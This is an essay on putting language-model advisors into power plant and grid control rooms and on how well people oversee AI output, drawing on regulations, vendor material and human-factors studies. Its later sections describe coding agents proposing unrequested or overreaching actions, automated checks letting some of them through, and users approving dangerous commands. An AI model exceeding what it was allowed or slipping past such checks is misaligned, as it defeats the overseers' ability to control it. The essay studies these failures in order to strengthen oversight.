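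Other claims come from an earlier Atomic Canyon tool at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The plant's owner, PG&E, aimed to cut document searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the work there proved the AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors, but gives no test figures. Ordinary use can't prove this, because a user who doesn't notice a wrong answer won't report it.

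In a useful test, experts would check a random sample of answers against the documents. If they checked 300 answers and found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1%. If staff at each of the 94 reactors asked 50 questions a day, they could get up to 47 seriously wrong answers among 4,700 each day. Most would probably do no harm, because an engineer writing a report has time to open the cited page. The same error rate would be much more worrying in a control room.

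Outsiders can test part of the system themselves, because Atomic Canyon has released the FERMI models publicly. Comparing whole products is harder. In September 2025 the industry had no standard benchmarks for the quality of nuclear AI tools, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*. Atomic Canyon agreed to develop some with Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a government laboratory. Because the company has an interest in how its own products score, the laboratory should keep some of the test questions secret from it.

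### The troubleshooting feature

EPRI leads the work on NIVA's third part, a troubleshooting assistant. In March it was due between April and June 2026, but at the August launch Atomic Canyon was still developing it and planned a pilot for later in the year. Austin's slides describe its output as plans for dealing with degraded components or system conditions. Another EPRI presentation, EPRI (2026), calls it "AI-assisted problem diagnosis and resolution".

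According to Nuclear Engineering International, the feature will guide plant staff through a problem step by step and suggest which part may have failed. Every suggestion will include citations, so engineers can "instantly verify the advice" against plant records before acting on it.

An engineer can't verify a diagnosis just by checking its citations. Suppose the assistant suggests that a pump is vibrating because of a worn bearing, and cites a report of the same fault at another plant. The engineer can open the report and confirm that the other pump had a worn bearing. To find out whether this pump has one, somebody has to measure the vibration or open the casing. A correct citation could even lead the engineer to trust the diagnosis more than the evidence justifies, because the engineer has checked something and found it true.

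This is probably still a good use of a language model. A plant can often take a faulty pump out of service and use its spare, which gives engineers hours or days to test the suggestion. A list of six possible causes drawn from the whole industry's experience may include one that nobody at the plant has seen. The feature would become a problem if a board operator started using it during an upset, when there might be only minutes to act.

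### Advisors with live data

Before NIVA, in *eGridGPT*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a US government laboratory, proposed putting a language model in the control room for electricity grid operators. They pointed out that the US grid reliability standards alone ran to 1,926 pages, which no operator can search in an emergency.

In this design, an operator asks a question while the system receives live measurements and results from the kinds of programs that MISO lost in 2003. The language model suggests several actions. A digital twin of the grid simulates each one, and the software discards any that would cause serious trouble, such as a large outage. The operator can add a complication, such as a failed communications link, and run the simulations again before choosing.

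The report leaves the final choice to a person because the software can't carry out its own suggestions and "is not legally accountable". Legal accountability determines who gets the blame if something goes wrong, but it doesn't give the operator more time or information to judge the suggestions. The simulation would help with that, provided the digital twin has the right lines in service, which MISO's model did not.

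Choi and colleagues tested a much more modest use, matching equipment that often has different names in the grid's live model and its planning model. Staff can take weeks to do this. Mistral 7B, a small language model, produced matches in about a minute, and a simulation based on them closely followed the live model for one event. The matching was useful office work, but the test involved no operators and no advice about running the grid. The researchers also planned to measure eGridGPT against the exam that grid operators have to pass. A good score would show that it could answer questions about the rules, but not how people would use its advice.

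Later tools began with narrower tasks. In 2025, for example, California's grid operator announced a pilot of Genie, software that reads reports of equipment outages. Emerson's current product for power plants is closer to what Choi and colleagues had in mind.

The Ovation Virtual Advisor runs alongside Emerson's control system and uses the plant's own data, configuration and history. According to Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?*, such advisors can suggest root causes, recommend corrective actions and guide operators through troubleshooting. Emerson is also adding agents for particular jobs, including start-ups and alarm management. The company says the AI doesn't control the process directly.

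Emerson also states that this guidance reduces cognitive burden, but it gives no measurements, and its "real-world example" doesn't name a plant. Some of the features could add to the burden, since the AI is meant to identify problems earlier than ordinary alarms do and to send operators "contextualized alerts". Unless each alert replaces an existing alarm, operators have more to read.

### How a document tool becomes a live advisor

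A plant could get from a search tool to live advice through a series of small upgrades.

| Step | What the model reads | Example | What a person has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry documents | Guides, standards and past events | NIVA today | The cited page |
| The plant's own records | Procedures and maintenance history | Atomic Canyon's tool at Diablo Canyon | The cited page, and whether it is current |
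| Possible causes of a fault | The same records and a described symptom | NIVA's planned troubleshooting feature | The equipment |
| Live advice on request | Current readings as well | Emerson's advisor | Other instruments, in the time available |
| Live advice without a request | Current readings, all the time | Emerson's alerts and agents | Other instruments, while dealing with everything else |

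Each upgrade makes commercial sense. Axios reports that Atomic Canyon plans to win more contracts with individual plants, like the one at Diablo Canyon, and a tool that already holds a plant's procedures would be more useful if it also had data on which pump was running. Users may see the same chat window after each upgrade, so the confidence they gained from checking answers against source pages could carry over to advice they can't check that way.

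The biggest change comes at the third step, when a person can no longer look up the answer. A plant should therefore treat that upgrade as a new product, with its own tests, even if the vendor delivers it as a routine update. The fourth step brings another large change because the operator now has a time limit.

Training simulators are a safer place to take these steps. Nuclearn and GSE Solutions are adding AI to nuclear simulators for operator training and analysis, according to Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (2026). This brings language models closer to use in the control room, but it also lets researchers test how real operators respond to wrong advice without endangering anyone.

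### The December 2025 guidance

Cyber security agencies from seven countries published joint voluntary advice on AI in industrial plants on 3 December 2025. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency [CISA], 2025) covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. BP, which ran the Toledo refinery at the time of the fire, was among the companies that contributed to the advice.

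The agencies warn that AI can raise false alarms, which distract operators, increase their cognitive load and may lead to further errors. They also expect people who rely on AI to miss critical information when the AI misses it (an omission error) and to lose the skill of running equipment by hand. They suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses. This is good advice for a pump that someone can walk up to and listen to, but checking takes longer when the only other source is an outside operator who is already busy.

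CISA's guidance also describes where plants usually put each kind of AI. Predictive models tend to run close to the equipment, while language models usually stay on the business network, sometimes with data exported from the plant. NIVA fits this pattern, but a language model on the operator's console would not, and its connection to the plant network could give hackers a way in. The agencies therefore prefer systems that push data out of the plant network over ones that let the AI reach into it. An advisor that relied on exported data would need a visible check that the data was still arriving, because operators may not notice a silent failure, as happened at FirstEnergy.

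The agencies ask owners to know how often a system will raise false alarms and how often it will miss real problems, and to compare the false positives with "the base rate of true positives". This is the right comparison, but a vendor can't make it alone, because only the plant's records show how often its pumps really fail.

The guidance doesn't apply this to its own worked example, an imaginary AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The system must cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, but its false alarms need only be "rare". A plant could write a better requirement, such as no more than three false alarms for each real failure, which would allow 30 a year for generators that fail ten times a year in total.

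The agencies recommend keeping people involved in decisions. For systems that only advise, they suggest sending the recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. This works well for maintenance, where a planner can consider a recommendation for a week, but it doesn't help an operator who has two minutes to decide, and the agencies offer nothing specific for that situation. More usefully for control rooms, they say owners should be able to switch AI features off, should set the level of performance at which the plant returns to its ordinary systems, and should first ask whether an established technology would do the job.

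### What counts as a safety decision

The guidance's strongest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, because they can invent plausible facts. CISA defines safety as the physical safety of people and property, but doesn't define a safety decision.

A vendor could argue that an advisor never makes a decision, because the operator does. The guidance offers some support for this. Its definition of AI lists recommendations and decisions separately, and elsewhere it cites advising operators as an example of how plants may use AI.

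But the sentence comes directly after a warning that invented facts would give operators wrong information for their decisions. That harm can only happen when a person acts on what the AI tells them, so exempting all advice would leave out the danger the agencies had just described. At Marshall, for example, the word "false" helped get the pumps restarted, although the analyst never touched them.

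It seems more useful to ask whether the operator could have caught the bad advice before it did harm. If an advisor recommends closing a valve because a drum is 90% full, and a second gauge on the screen confirms the level, the operator has made the decision. If it recommends ignoring a pressure alarm because the sensor has drifted, and there is no second sensor, the model has in effect made the decision, even if the operator presses the button. During an alarm flood, the model can in effect make the valve decision too, because the operator no longer has time to look at the second gauge.

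By this test, advice to wait is as much a safety decision as advice to act, and so is moving an alarm so far down a list that nobody will read it.

There are good reasons for a strict limit. Plants already need formal evidence before they rely heavily on an alarm and its operator, and it would be odd to require less evidence for a language model. The model's answers can change with the wording of the question, and engineers usually build in some randomness, as CISA points out. A vendor may also replace the model, and the old test results may then no longer apply. A simple ban is easy to remember on a night shift, and it would prevent a document tool from becoming a live advisor without anyone deciding that it should.

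The drawback of a strict ban is that operators still have to make these decisions, often with poor information. At Toledo, a warning that the drum held naphtha might have saved two lives, and a strict ban would have kept an advisor from giving it. Nearly everything in a refinery can affect safety, so a broad ban would also keep an advisor from finding an emergency procedure. Some operators would probably ask a chatbot on their own phones instead, which would have no information about the plant.

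Models have also improved a great deal since December 2025, which weakens the argument that they invent facts. But a better model doesn't give operators more time to check its answers, so the argument about checking is unaffected.

A strict limit seems right for advice that would cancel a serious alarm or delay a shutdown, but too strict for a message that names a written procedure and a reading the operator can see. Allowing all advice to shut down could also be a mistake at some sites. Shutting down is usually the safer choice in a refinery, but a grid operator who needlessly disconnects a line or a city can cause the outage they were trying to prevent.

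### The nuclear regulator's position

The NRC has no settled rule for language model advisors in control rooms. In February 2025 Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist, called the current regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt" to AI, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). He was referring to a review of gaps in the regulations, and the agency was also looking at more specific requirements.

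The review found more problems in the regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations. It identified 71 guides with potential gaps and sorted them into eight categories, Nuclear Engineering International reports. The first category, "implied manual actions", covers guides written on the assumption that a human does the work. Suppose a guide calls for an operator to verify that a valve is closed. If the operator reads an advisor's report that the valve is closed, it isn't obvious whether that counts as verification. For oversight purposes, it should not count unless the operator has also looked at the valve's own position signal.

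US rules already allow only licensed operators to handle a reactor's controls, but that restriction doesn't cover where operators get their advice. At its AI workshop on 15 September 2026, the NRC was still discussing regulatory and technical considerations with the industry, and the agenda included the NRC's "regulatory readiness plans". A plant that wanted an advisor at the console would probably have to make its own case under the existing rules for control room changes.

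### A framework for testing nuclear language models

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026), from Idaho National Laboratory, sets out what such a case might contain. The researchers presented their framework in July at PSAM 18, a conference on safety assessment. It adapts an earlier guide to testing control room designs.

GAINE divides a language model's life cycle into four phases: preparing the data, developing the model, deploying it and monitoring it. In each phase, evaluators ask whether the developers built the model correctly, whether it works for its purpose and how it compares with the alternatives. They can answer each question with automatic tests, human judgement or both. The four phases, three questions and two methods make 24 kinds of evaluation.

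Boring and colleagues consider human evaluation necessary when a model's output will be used for safety or operations and an error could do harm. They also want it for "invisible failures", in which a plausible answer hides a gap in the model's knowledge. Automatic tests can miss both problems. In work on MIRACLE, a small language model for searching the NRC's public documents, good automatic scores did not always match how well people could use the model or how much they trusted it.

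The framework's most informative evaluation for NIVA would compare two groups of engineers. Half would look for past events with NIVA and half with the old search, and experts would count what each group missed. For an advisor at the console, the equivalent is the simulator trial with deliberately wrong advice.

The framework has no pass marks and doesn't yet specify which measurements to use. Boring and colleagues leave that to later guidance. They also allow a lighter set of tests for narrow tools and for small updates to a model that has already passed. This is reasonable, because repeating all 24 evaluations for every update would waste effort. But small updates could also turn a document tool into a live advisor, so evaluators should judge an update by what people will use the tool for, not by how much of the software has changed.

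### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further and made human oversight a legal requirement. Article 14 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard it, and stop the system. A related article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

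These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the EU's governments and Parliament backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group of uses that includes energy supply. Companies should plan for that date but check the amended law.

The high-risk list includes safety components used in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water, so an advisor in a power station or grid control centre could qualify. Oil refining is not on the list, but a refinery's system could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment. A tool like NIVA that only finds documents would probably not qualify.

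Whether the law applies to a live advisor at all depends on whether the advisor is a "safety component". In the 2024 text, the term includes a component whose failure endangers people or property. That could well cover an advisor whose wrong diagnosis leads an operator to keep a damaged unit running. A vendor would reply that the operator and the ordinary alarms provide the safety, and that the advisor is an extra. This is the same dispute as the one over safety decisions.

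If Article 14 applies, it covers most of what human oversight needs, but it sets no minimum time for checking the advisor's messages. A trained operator could have clear instructions and a stop button, and still receive eight messages in ten minutes with time to check only two. To find out whether the oversight was effective, a regulator would have to watch operators use the advisor during a simulated alarm flood.

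## How people check AI agents and medical alerts

There appears to be no published trial of board operators checking a language model advisor, but people do similar checking in other jobs. Programmers who are asked to approve or reject an AI agent's commands before they run on their computers approve almost all of them. Doctors dismiss most of the software alerts they get about the drugs they prescribe. In both jobs, people usually click whatever lets them get on with their work. Some rules of alarm management should help, but advice is harder to judge than an alarm, and cutting the number of requests doesn't by itself make people check the rest more carefully.

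### Approving what a coding agent does

A coding agent is a language model that writes programs and runs commands, including ones that delete files or change a live database. Many coding agents ask the user for permission before running a command. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful user would approve the same share if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether people read the requests. Somebody would have to plant a harmful request and see whether users reject it.

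In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers approved or refused requests in a test environment without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An AI model used as an automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

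Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default in its own product. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so real users may be more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but it may also have occurred because people who click quickly get through more requests.

The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Using both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A plant may likewise gain very little from having a person approve an advisor's recommendations, unless that person checks something the software didn't.

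An agent's requests for approval are often hard to judge, even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents working with people's files and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make its effects clear. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

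A long record of approvals is weak evidence that an AI is reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A plant shouldn't relax its checks on an advisor just because operators have accepted its last 500 recommendations.

### Missing faults in finished work

Other studies test whether people can find mistakes in work an AI has completed. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, along with statements a language model had written about what each function's result should be. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct statements as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, which is no better than chance. They were about equally confident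 in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed how people checked an AI agent's work. Each of 36 participants completed six programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's program contained a fault that the supplied tests did not detect. The instructions warned that passing the tests didn't guarantee a correct program. Participants could read the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

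Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most of them had done some checking, but they often didn't test the part that was wrong.

| How far the checking got | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| A check aimed at something the task required | 40 |
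| A result that exposed the fault | 35 |
| The participant recognised the fault | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways, one of them by reading the code.

In a billing task, the agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not. A board operator has the same problem when an advisor diagnoses a failing pump. Checking three screens feels thorough, but it doesn't test the diagnosis if they would show the same readings with a working pump.

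Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into the repair rather than checking, but the difference still suggests that finding a plausible mistake can take minutes, which an operator may not have during an upset.

After three tasks, participants saw how their programs had performed. They then fixed 51% of the hidden faults, up from 28%. Their confidence and the share of tasks with some extra checking barely changed, but the checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because no group went without the feedback.

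People also seemed more alert after an obvious failure, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a task with such a failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The last group had only six people, so this result needs repeating. The overall success rate of 39% also depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

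People who check an AI's output also have to do that work on top of understanding the problem. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports an experiment on reading code in which AI assistance increased workload for both short and long programs, and for people with different amounts of experience. Participants still had to understand the code, and they also had to manage the assistant and compare its answers with their own understanding.

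### When doctors override alerts

Prescribing software compares each new order with the patient's allergies, other drugs and medical record. If it finds a possible problem, it interrupts the doctor, who can change the order or override the alert. Poly and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46% to 96%. A meta-analysis by Felisberto and colleagues (2024), *Override Rate of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found a combined override rate of about 90% for alerts about possible drug interactions.

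Many overrides are sensible. A warning about two drugs is of little use if the patient has safely taken both for years and the doctor already monitors the risk. In alarm management terms, the alert is true but still a nuisance. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) studied 157,483 alerts. Doctors overrode 53% of them, and reviewers who examined a sample considered about half of the overrides appropriate, which leaves a large number that were not.

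Clinicians are less likely to accept a reminder when they receive many of them or see the same ones repeatedly. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. If that effect compounds, three extra reminders would reduce the likelihood to about a third of its original level. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The study was observational, and patients who set off many reminders may be the most complicated to treat. Still, the pattern is consistent with experience of chattering alarms in control rooms.

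Hospitals have had some success with interrupting people less often. *Improving Acceptance of Computerized Prescribing Alerts in Ambulatory Care* (Shah et al., 2006) describes a system that interrupted doctors only for the more serious problems and displayed the rest without stopping them. Of 18,115 alerts in six months, 29% interrupted the doctor, and doctors accepted 67% of those. That is far above the usual acceptance rate for drug interaction alerts, though it doesn't prove that patients were safer.

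*Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen and colleagues, 2014) reports that a cardiac ward in Boston cut its audible bedside alarms by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967. The ward stopped sounding minor alarms that usually cleared on their own, and raised some others to the "crisis" level, which required a nurse to respond. It reported no harm from missed alarms, but serious harm is rare enough that one ward could easily see none by chance.

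Doctors behave differently when software gives them a diagnosis instead of a warning. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays, with suggestions they were told came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. A plant therefore can't assume that its most experienced operators will catch bad advice just because they have learned to ignore bad alarms.

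### Experiments on getting people to check

Showing an explanation is the most common remedy for overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. They did little when checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it.

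Experiments with language models mostly agree. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, explanations gave programmers no overall benefit. Programmers were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, and more confident with poor explanations than with none. The explanations restated the AI's claim in ordinary language, so the programmers had more to read but no new evidence. By contrast, *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) reports less mental load when an assistant offered concrete tests that helped people judge its code. These findings further support showing an operator one decisive reading instead of a longer argument.

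Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose lower-carbohydrate replacements for ingredients in meals. Some had to make their own choice first, while others had to wait for the AI's suggestion or ask to see it. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs lowest.

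Deciding before seeing an AI's advice makes people more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. If the AI is better than the person, deciding first could do more harm than good.

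*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect support for thinking first. Liu and colleagues gave 77 people a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. People who relied on it less tended to read the task carefully at the start, while those who relied on it more tended to skip that step and copy whole passages. These are correlations, so careful people may simply do both. Some participants doubted an answer, asked the chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted the error anyway. Liu and colleagues also warn that forcing people to think can burden them and lead them to reject good advice.

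When there is time, such as during a slow fault on a quiet shift, a board operator could name a likely cause before opening the advisor's diagnosis. This would also help the operator stay in practice. During an alarm flood, naming a cause first would delay help when the operator needs it most, and a quick guess may be no better than chance.

### Why advice is harder to review than an alarm

After rationalisation, an alarm has a known correct response, so a manager can later check whether the operator gave it. A prescribing alert warns of a known danger, but the right response depends on the patient. An advisor's message may describe a situation that nobody has reviewed, and the correct response may not become clear for weeks.

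The message also includes arguments for its conclusion, which may be one the operator already favors. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models tend to agree with their users, which can reinforce what the users already believe. If an operator asks, "Is this column separation again?", an answer that agrees could strengthen a belief that the evidence doesn't support.

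Sometimes the message lacks what the person needs to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) raises this problem for people who approve an agent's actions. At Toledo, an approval screen that showed only the naphtha valve would have left out the most important fact, that the day shift had closed the tower's outlet.

Alarm practices need some changes before they can deal with these problems. Five of them are worth carrying over.

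### Ask only when a person must act

The Boston ward and the selective prescribing system both interrupted staff only when a case needed a response. An advisor should do the same, and write to a log when the operator doesn't need to act. If ordinary software can safely settle a question, such as whether two gauges agree, nobody should have to approve the answer.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on this rule alone. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an imaginary assistant for a day of emails and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting the user's travels publicly. Yan compared three ways of controlling the assistant's actions.

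| Who decided | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the person was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18 | 60% | 40% |
| An AI allowed routine actions and asked about the rest | 10 | 54% | 46% |
| Rules the person wrote beforehand | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

In the second group, the AI removed eight harmless requests and kept all seven bad ones. This raised the share of bad requests from 39% to 70%, but people did not become better at refusing them. That is some evidence against the idea that people approve bad requests mainly because harmless ones have tired them out. However, the study took about 11 minutes, which is probably too short for real fatigue to build up.

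The third group did worst, although its members had written their own rules. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They may have felt that the rules already protected them. Yan recruited some of this group later instead of assigning everyone at random, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Reducing the number of requests can also hide an important one. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automated check wrongly allowed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far, or about nine. A user who relied on the check would never have seen those nine. An advisor that filters its own messages therefore needs a log of what it withheld. Engineers should review a sample of that log each week because, unlike operators, they have time to find patterns in the messages that were wrongly withheld.

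### Cap the peak as well as the average

A low daily average doesn't help someone who receives 20 recommendations in ten minutes. Ancker's results on reminders during a single visit and Anthropic's on long sessions both suggest that people respond less carefully as requests accumulate, but neither study tested a cap on requests.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to explore what a cap might do. It assumes that a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some number of requests and then gets steadily worse:

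Share caught = 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − capacity), but never below 20%

In Turan's simulation, the share of dangerous actions caught by a reviewer with a capacity of 25 falls to half by the 50th request and to a fifth from the 65th onward. When the simulated agent asked about all 125 of its actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it asked about only the riskiest 64%, the figure fell to 42%. Asking less can therefore be safer if people tire in this way, but the simulation doesn't show that they do, because Turan chose the formula for how the reviewer tires and tested no human reviewers.

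An operator's available time gives a more practical limit. If each message takes a minute, a cap of three every ten minutes leaves seven minutes for the plant. The advisor also needs a way to handle a fourth message, because a filling drum can't wait for the operator as a coding agent usually can. It could merge messages about the same cause, or replace an older message with a more urgent one. If the number of urgent messages still exceeds the cap, that should trigger a written plan, such as calling in another operator or moving the unit to a safe state.

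Choosing a different AI system can also reduce how much work people have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Buyers who compare advisors only by accuracy would miss this difference.

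### Ration high priority

A priority label is of little use when most alarms share it, as they did at Milford Haven. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) examined the equivalent problem at two hospitals. One sorted its drug interaction alerts into levels by severity, and the other showed them all in the same way. Doctors complied with all of the most severe alerts at the first hospital but only 34% at the second. For moderately severe alerts, the rates were 29% and 10%.

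The perfect score is less impressive because the first hospital's software made doctors cancel one of the drugs before they could continue. The improvement for moderate alerts is better evidence for sorting, since doctors could still override those. But the two hospitals may have differed in other ways.

Blocking an action can also do harm. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial of an alert that made it very difficult to prescribe two interacting drugs together. Doctors gave the desired response to 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had delays in treatment they needed. An advisor that locks a valve until someone answers could cause similar harm in a plant.

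Advice is also harder to prioritize. Engineers can list dangerous drug pairs or alarm conditions in advance, but an advisor may produce a message that fits no category. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings for actions whose consequences are hard to reverse. That is a sensible starting point, and people seem to respond to visible consequences. The user had asked for neither action, but people across Yan's three groups approved 90% of requests to phone the airport and only 32% of requests to post publicly about the user's travels.

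The weakness is that some serious mistakes look harmless. "Keep running and check again in an hour" calls for no change to the plant, but it could be the worst advice of the shift. Fixed rules should give high priority to any recommendation that delays a shutdown or dismisses a serious alarm. The language model shouldn't set that priority, because a model that has misdiagnosed the fault will probably misjudge its urgency too.

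### Make deferrals expire

The closest thing to shelving an alarm in a coding agent is the "don't ask again" button, which may have no time limit. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have clicked it for commands or switched off permission requests altogether. Nearly half of active command-line users have written standing rules to allow certain commands, and the share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are so broad that the agent can run almost anything.

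An operator might tell an advisor to stop warning about a pump because a mechanic has just inspected it. That instruction is reasonable for the rest of the shift, but it could hide a real failure a month later. An expiry time would stop an instruction given on one busy afternoon from applying for years. The next shift should also be able to see the instruction, as with a shelved alarm.

None of these studies compares temporary permissions with permanent ones, so the case for temporary ones rests mainly on alarm practice and common sense. They also have a drawback, because each expired deferral brings back a request that the person has already answered, and Ancker's study links repeated reminders with lower acceptance. For example, a monthly warning about two drugs is unnecessary when the patient has taken them together for ten years.

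Deferrals would often work better if they ended when the facts changed. The drug warning could return if the dose rises or the patient's kidneys get worse. The pump warning could return if vibration increases by a set amount, with a long time limit as a backup. Someone has to choose the right measurement, but an operator should be able to name one before silencing the advisor. If nobody can say what should bring the warning back, that is a good reason to keep the time limit short.

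### Plant errors and count the misses

Planted errors showed whether people were catching mistakes, which approval rates, confidence and the number of checks did not. Without planted errors, Anthropic would have known only that users approved 97% of requests, and Dissanayake and colleagues would have seen mostly busy, confident programmers. Airports already use this method by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage.

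A plant should use its training simulator for most tests that give operators deliberately wrong advice, because such advice on a live console could lead an operator to disturb a healthy unit. Even if the software blocked the resulting action, the operator would have spent time on a false problem and might later dismiss genuine advice as another test. For live use, engineers could insert errors into low-stakes work, such as a drafted maintenance note, and reveal each one immediately afterwards.

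Ten tests with planted errors are far too few to rank individual operators. An operator who catches nine of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. If a site pools its operators' results and they catch 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 82% to 95%, which is enough to judge the advisor and the training.

Even a good score in a simulator exercise may overstate how well operators will catch errors on shift. In a laboratory search task, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, 2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only one image in 100 did. If one recommendation in five is wrong during the exercise but only one in 500 is wrong on shift, operators will probably miss a larger share of the real errors. Planting errors less often would make the test more realistic, but the site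 would need much longer to collect enough results.

The choice of errors matters at least as much. The correct response to a dangerous command to delete everything is known, but advice to "monitor the level for ten more minutes" may be right or wrong depending on the inflow. Experienced operators should write the planted advice from past incidents, including both mistaken reassurance and mistaken calls to act, and agree beforehand on which reading would expose each error. If they can't agree on what a competent operator should have noticed, the plant can't score the test fairly, and it probably shouldn't rely on an operator to catch that mistake on shift.
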